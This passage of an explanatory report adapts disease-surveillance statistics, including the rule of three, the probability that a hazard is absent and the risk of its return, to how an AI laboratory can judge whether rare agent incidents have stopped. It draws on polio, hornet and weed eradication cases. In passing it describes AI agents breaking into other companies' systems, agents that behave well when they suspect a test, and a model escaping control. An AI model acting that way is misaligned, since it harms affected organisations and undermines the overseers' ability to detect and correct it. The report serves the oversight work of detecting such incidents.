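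A laboratory should therefore search its records on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and also after events that make an unseen incident more likely. The table lists events that should trigger an extra search.

| Event | Records to search |
| --- | --- |
| Another developer discloses a failure that could have happened here | Every run with similar tools or access, including those in environments thought to be sealed |
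| A control turns out to have been switched off or badly set up | Everything since someone last verified that it worked |
| Reviewers confirm a new kind of incident | Old sessions with the same signs, including reports they discarded |
| An earlier search turns out to have missed some records | The missing records first, then other places where records could be |
| A much better monitor becomes available | A sample of the archive, then all of it if the sample contains anything new |

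The first row should be applied selectively, because developers now disclose AI failures often. The test for whether to search is the same as for whether to check a report. If an automated search costs $50,000 and catching a break-in early saves $5 million, the search is worthwhile when it has more than a 1% chance of finding one. OpenAI's disclosure easily justified a search at a company that was running thousands of similar tests. A news story about a chatbot's bad medical advice wouldn't justify searching the logs of coding agents.

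For common harms, such as fraud with AI-generated voices, these triggers are largely unnecessary. An office that already receives thousands of true reports a month learns more from counting them properly than from searching for more.

It is hard to make a search both fast and complete. Anthropic says it relied on a quick search by AI agents in July partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon, and the quick search let it warn the affected organisations within a week. The wide scan took until September. Doing both in that order is sensible if the first announcement describes which records the search covered and calls the count provisional.

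A laboratory can't search for unreported incidents in transcripts it has deleted. Anthropic found the January incident in August only because it still had the transcript. If privacy or cost prevents a laboratory from keeping every transcript that long, it can at least keep a short record of the tools and outside addresses the agent used. That record will show which sessions a later search can no longer check, though it won't establish whether an incident happened.

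## Deciding what an absence of incidents proves

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found no break-ins beyond the four it already knew about. An office that watches for a rare failure will often get this kind of result and must decide how much it proves. The methods in this section are for rare failures. By contrast, if an office that normally confirms 1,000 cases of AI-enabled fraud a month suddenly confirms none, its reporting has almost certainly broken down.

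### The rule of three

The 3 / n limit used earlier for random samples comes from a short calculation. Suppose each session has a probability r of containing an incident. The chance that n independent sessions contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a quiet record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so:

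r ≈ 3 / n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30.

If the office catches only some incidents, it has effectively observed fewer sessions, and the limit becomes 3 / (n × sensitivity). Suppose the imaginary laboratory confirms no incidents in a month with 10 million sessions. Its monitor and second check together catch 85.5% of incidents, so this result is still compatible with an average of up to 3.5 incidents a month. If they caught only 30%, the limit would be ten a month. After 12 such months without a confirmed incident, at 85.5% sensitivity, the limit is about 0.3 a month.

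*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that these limits become too pessimistic when people combine them. For example, a laboratory that watches for ten kinds of failure and finds none might add ten limits of 3.5 incidents a month and conclude that up to 35 are possible. Because it saw no incidents at all, the limit for all ten kinds together is still 3.5. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) adds that using a cautious limit in later decisions can backfire, and recommends using everything known about the risk instead.

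### The probability that a hazard is absent

A manager may also want to know how likely it is that a hazard is gone. Veterinary agencies face this question when a country claims to be free of an animal disease. Martin, Cameron and Greiner's *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* sets out a method for answering it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes this method as now the standard one.

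Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a 50% chance of having a certain hazard, and a 90% chance of detecting it if present. About 500 have the hazard, and 450 of those detect it. The other 50 record nothing, as do the 500 without the hazard. So 500 of the 550 laboratories with empty records, or 91%, are free of the hazard. If the chance of detection is only 30%, 350 laboratories miss the hazard, and the figure falls to 500 of 850, or 59%.

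In general, if p is the probability that the hazard is present before anyone looks, and S is the probability that the system would detect it, then:

probability of absence after no detections = (1 − p) / (1 − p × S)

S is the chance that the system catches at least one incident during the period, not the share of incidents it catches, so it depends on how many incidents the hazard would cause. An analyst has to choose a level, called the design prevalence, and can then say only whether the hazard is present at that level or above. The table applies this to a laboratory that catches 85.5% of incidents and starts with p at 50%.

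| Average incidents a month if the hazard is present | S for one month | Probability of absence after 1 quiet month | After 12 quiet months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | 57% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 8.2% | 52% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 50% | 53% |

A year without incidents is very strong evidence against a hazard that would cause one every month, but hardly any evidence against a hazard that would cause one every eight years.

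The choice of p matters less once there is good evidence. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimated the probability that Sweden was free of a tapeworm that infects foxes. Lowering the initial probability of infection to 20% raised the estimate for 2000 from 53% to 82%, but made no difference to the estimate for the end of 2009. But lowering the design prevalence in foxes from 1% to 0.05% reduced the 2009 estimate to 54%.

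### Allowing for the hazard's return

A hazard can come back between one period and the next. If q is the probability that it is still present after a quiet month, and r is now the chance that it returns before the next, the next month starts with:

p = q + r − q × r

The analyst then applies the first formula again. Each quiet month raises the probability of absence and each gap between months lowers it slightly, so the probability eventually stops rising. If r and S stay constant and r is smaller than S, it levels off at:

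highest probability of absence = (1 − r / S) / (1 − r)

Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated the probability that Australia was free of polio after years without a detected case. If one person in 100,000 were infected, the country's reporting of paralysed children would have had about an 8% chance of detecting polio in any month. They put the chance of importation at about 0.3% a month, based on one detected importation in 30 years. After five years without a detected case, the probability that infection was below that level was 96.9%. Without the risk of importation, it would have been over 99%.

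Waiting longer would hardly have helped, since the estimate after 20 years without a detected case was only 97.8%. Doctors were collecting adequate stool samples from only 29% of the paralysed children they reported. If Australia had met WHO's targets for reporting and sampling, the estimate would have reached 99.4% within three years.

The chance that a problem will return is often little more than a guess. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, first assumed a 1% or 5% chance each year that the disease would be introduced. The researchers then added another value because the disease had reappeared in Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak.

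### Testing the model on Nigeria's missed polio

Nigeria went 23 months without detecting wild polio before the virus reappeared in Borno in July 2016. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) used this period to test the model.

The researchers began with the steps needed to detect one infected child. The infection has to cause paralysis (0.5%), someone has to report it (about 90%), staff have to collect adequate stool samples (about 99%), and the laboratory has to find the virus (97%). Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of detecting a single infection through paralysis. They made a similar calculation for sewage tests, then combined the results for all 774 local government areas. If one in 100,000 children were infected in at least one area, the whole system would have only a 5–9% chance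 of detecting polio each month.

The model estimated an 85% probability that Nigeria was free of polio by July 2016 and, for the next quiet period, a 98% probability by August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped. Nightingale and colleagues consider both results consistent with what happened. This is only modest evidence for the model, because an estimate of 85% would have been consistent with either outcome in 2016. The researchers also knew both outcomes when they built the model. If they had chosen a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the model would have given a high probability of freedom from polio by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading.

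An earlier forecast, which used data up to March 2015, did worse. It gave an 84% probability that Nigeria had eliminated wild polio, and a probability of over 99% that, if the virus remained, a case would appear by the end of 2015. The virus did remain, but no case appeared until July 2016.

A quiet month adds evidence that a hazard is absent only if the system had a new chance to detect it. Suppose a system normally has a 30% chance of detecting a hazard each month, but there is a 10% chance that any hazard present is somewhere the system can't detect it at all. If the probability that there is no hazard starts at 50%, it rises to 90% after 12 quiet months, compared with 99% without the blind spot. With the blind spot, it can never exceed 91%, however many quiet months follow.

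A second detection method helps only if it can catch what the first one misses. Nightingale and colleagues assumed that paralysis reports and sewage tests worked independently, but found a weak correlation (0.28) between their sensitivities. Conflict can keep both doctors and sewage collectors out of a district. Similarly, two AI monitors add little if neither receives logs from the agents that run overnight.

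### How officials declared hazards gone

The Washington State and US Departments of Agriculture declared the northern giant hornet eradicated in December 2024, after three years without a confirmed detection. The state destroyed the last known nests in September 2021 and kept trapping in the affected county through 2024. Hornet colonies last only a year, so a surviving population would have had to build new nests three summers in a row without anyone confirming one. Johnson (2024), in *Invasive 'murder hornets,' first found in Washington state, are officially eradicated*, writes that neighbouring British Columbia had also had no confirmed reports since 2021, which made hornets less likely to cross the border again.

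Officials made the declaration despite an unresolved report. In October 2024, a resident of Kitsap County had photographed what appeared to be a hornet of some kind, but the state never obtained the insect. It set traps and asked residents for more sightings, found nothing, and planned to trap there again in 2025. This was a sensible compromise, because waiting to resolve every report could have delayed the declaration forever, but without continued surveillance nobody would have followed up the sighting.

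The polio programme also uses a three-year minimum. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio Certification*, a region can seek certification when all its countries have gone at least that long without wild polio "in the presence of certification standard surveillance". The Americas set this precedent in 1994.

In *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, Eichner and Dietz (1996) simulated how long poliovirus could spread silently among 200,000 people, to test whether three years without a case of paralysis was long enough to conclude that the virus had gone. After two years without a case, the probability of silent infections could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that the virus had gone, and even after five years the probability that it remained could be 0.1–1%.

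That analysis assumed that every case of paralysis would be reported, as *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs* points out. Poor reporting makes the necessary wait longer, while sewage testing shortens it. *Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation* adds that fading immunity could let the virus spread silently for more than three years.

In 2022, the commission that certifies polio eradication concluded that the traditional approach might no longer be justifiable and recommended a flexible one (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *GCC reviews global certification criteria*, 2022). But the commission's view is that certification could not come before 2029, even if transmission stopped at the end of 2026 (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission*, 2026). It also plans guidance on how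 regions already certified can show that they "would have detected" the virus if it had been circulating.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the waiting time

Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, studied when to stop searching for an invasive plant whose seeds can survive unseen in the soil. They recommend stopping when the expected cost of more surveys exceeds the expected benefit, rather than after a fixed period or at a fixed level of confidence. The benefit is a lower risk that the plant escapes and spreads after officials declare it gone.

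A laboratory can use a simplified version of this rule. Suppose surveillance costs $200,000 a month, the hazard starts with a 50% chance of being present, and it can't return once it has gone. The best waiting time minimises:

months waited × monthly cost + probability that the hazard is still present × loss from stopping too soon

| Loss from stopping too soon | Best wait if S is 30% a month | Chance that the hazard is still present | Best wait if S is 90% a month |
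| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 5 months | 14% | 2 months |
| $50 million | 13 months | 1% | 3 months |
| $500 million | 19 months | 0.1% | 4 months |

If S is 30%, a laboratory that always waited for 95% confidence would stop waiting after nine months. That is too long for the $5 million hazard and much too short for the $500 million one. Better detection shortens the wait even more than a lower cost of error does. If S is 90%, four months are enough even for the most expensive mistake in the table.

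The result also depends on how an analyst estimates the probability that the hazard is still present. Regan and colleagues found that officials should declare bitterweed eradicated after three years of surveys without a find. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, used the same data and got 11 years. They calculated the probability from the dates of past sightings instead of estimating how easy the plant was to detect and how long it persisted, and got much higher probabilities that the weed was still there. An office should therefore try more than one plausible method before it relies on a stopping date.

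### Why AI agents are harder to clear

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but copies of one model share its faults. Suppose agents break into other systems only after reading a particular kind of malicious web page, and such pages are online on just a few days a year. On any given day, such a page is either online for all the agents or for none, so a laboratory that runs 120 million sessions a year has only 365 independent trials. If it detects every incident and finds none all year, the rule still allows up to three bad days a year. If 1% of a day's roughly 330,000 sessions read the page, each bad day would bring about 3,300 incidents. Treating each session as an independent trial would have put the limit at three incidents a year.

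Running many copies makes it easier to rule out faults that need no rare trigger. A fault that affects one session in a million at random would cause about ten incidents a month at this laboratory, so a month with good detection and no reported incidents would be strong evidence against such a fault.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Suppose a test would expose a harmful tendency 90% of the time if the agent believed the situation was real, but the agent suspects a test in 80% of runs and behaves well in those. The test would then expose the tendency only 18% of the time. If the initial probability that the tendency is absent is 50%, a clean result raises it to 55%, rather than the 91% it would reach if the agent never suspected a test. Records of ordinary use are better evidence in this respect, provided the agent can't tell which sessions the laboratory monitors,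 but they still reveal little about situations that customers have not yet created.

For a harm that has never happened, such as a model escaping control and killing someone, p and S are largely guesswork. The rule of three can put an upper bound on the harm's rate under past conditions, but that bound may not apply once models become more capable or get new tools.

### Losing evidence when a new model arrives

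An AI company can replace a model several times in one year, and each release can bring back a fault that had disappeared. An animal disease, by contrast, may take years to return to a country.

Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance each month of detecting a certain fault if it is present. The laboratory initially put the probability that the fault was absent at 50%. After 12 months with the same model and no detection, that probability is 98.6%. The laboratory then releases a new model. The fault returned after two of its last ten releases, which suggests a 20% chance that it will return this time. The probability of absence falls to 0.986 × 0.8, or 79%, and it takes five months without a detection to get back above 95%.

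With only ten releases, the true chance of return could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Chance that the release brings the fault back | Probability of absence on release day | Quiet months needed to regain 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 94% | 1 |
| 20% | 79% | 5 |
| 50% | 49% | 9 |

If the laboratory releases a model every four months and each release has a 20% chance of bringing the fault back, the probability that the fault is absent never returns to 95%, however many quiet years go by. In the long run, it falls to about 74% on each release day and climbs to about 92% just before the next release. If the laboratory could detect the fault with 90% probability each month, that probability of absence would be back above 95% after one quiet month.

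The release may change S as well. A monitor that detected the old model's misbehaviour may miss the new one's, so the laboratory should plant cases based on the new model's transcripts before it treats months without reported incidents as evidence about that model. New uses have the same effect, so a year without reported incidents among coding agents is little evidence about agents that start handling bank transfers.

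Unlike a health ministry, which rarely knows when a traveller brings in a virus, a laboratory knows the date of every release and can watch most closely in the weeks that follow. It can also give the new model thousands of old tasks before release, though the model may identify some of these as tests. No one seems to have checked the freedom-from-disease model against AI incidents as Nightingale and colleagues did against polio, so these probabilities are better for comparing plans than for certifying that a system is safe.

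### Scaling surveillance down and back up

After a long quiet period, there is a good case for reducing surveillance, but only if the laboratory can accept a longer delay before it notices that a hazard has returned. Once the probability that the hazard is absent is close to its ceiling, further quiet months barely raise it. The people who read the alerts could instead look for harms that are happening now.

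Suppose full surveillance has a 30% chance of detecting a hazard each month and a reduced version has a 10% chance. A returned hazard would go unnoticed for an average of 3.3 months under the full version and ten months under the reduced one. If the chance of return is 2% a month, the cut adds this much to the expected loss each month:

0.02 × monthly damage × (10 − 3.3)

The extra loss is about $40,000 if the hazard is agents that delete files and cause $300,000 in damage a month, and about $4 million if it is agents that break into other companies and cause $30 million in damage a month. A cut that saves $150,000 a month is therefore sensible for the first hazard but not for the second.

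The cut also weakens the evidence. In this example, a record with no confirmed incidents can support at most an 82% probability of absence, down from 95%. Managers who look only at the number of confirmed incidents would not notice the change, because that number would stay at zero. For this reason, Watkins and colleagues argue that countries need sensitive surveillance well beyond the period required for certification.

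A laboratory that cuts back on monitoring should reduce human review first, because it can hire reviewers again within months but can't recover logs it never saved. It should keep saving logs and planting occasional test cases.

Relaxing the controls is a separate decision. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated in October 2015 that there was a 91% chance that Kano had eliminated the virus. The paper warned that this did not justify any immediate reduction in vaccination, because the model assumed that frequent vaccination campaigns would continue. Likewise, if agents have deleted no files for a year in which a person had to approve every deletion, the record doesn't show what they would do without that requirement.

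An office should decide in advance what will trigger a return to full surveillance, because after years without incidents its staff will be tempted to explain away each warning. The table lists some possible triggers.

| Event | Why the quiet record is no longer enough | When to scale down again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model, tool or type of customer | The hazard may have returned with it | When quiet months since the change have restored the chosen level of confidence |
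| Managers relax a control | The record comes from sessions that had the control | The same, counting only sessions since the change |
| A confirmed incident | The hazard is present | When the laboratory has fixed the cause and a new quiet period has passed |
| An unresolved report of severe harm | The evidence can't rule out an incident | When a targeted search finds nothing, as in Kitsap County |
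| Reviewers miss more planted cases, or reports of look-alikes fall unexpectedly | S may be lower than assumed | When the laboratory has found the reason and recalculated its confidence |

A confirmed incident can also show that earlier ones were missed. Polio laboratories look for "orphan" viruses, which differ so much genetically from any known relative that they must have spread undetected for a long time. By October 2025, nearly a quarter of that year's detections of circulating vaccine-derived virus were orphans. If an AI laboratory confirms an incident and then finds that the same fault had been causing undetected incidents for six months, it should lower its estimate of S for every similar hazard, including those with no incidents on record.

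People who run a programme may be too optimistic about when it will succeed. The polio programme's plan for 2026 aimed to stop the last wild transmission that year, but the independent certification commission called this "highly unlikely". A laboratory that wants to cut surveillance of a dangerous failure should likewise have its estimates of S and the chance of return checked by someone outside the team who gains nothing from the savings.
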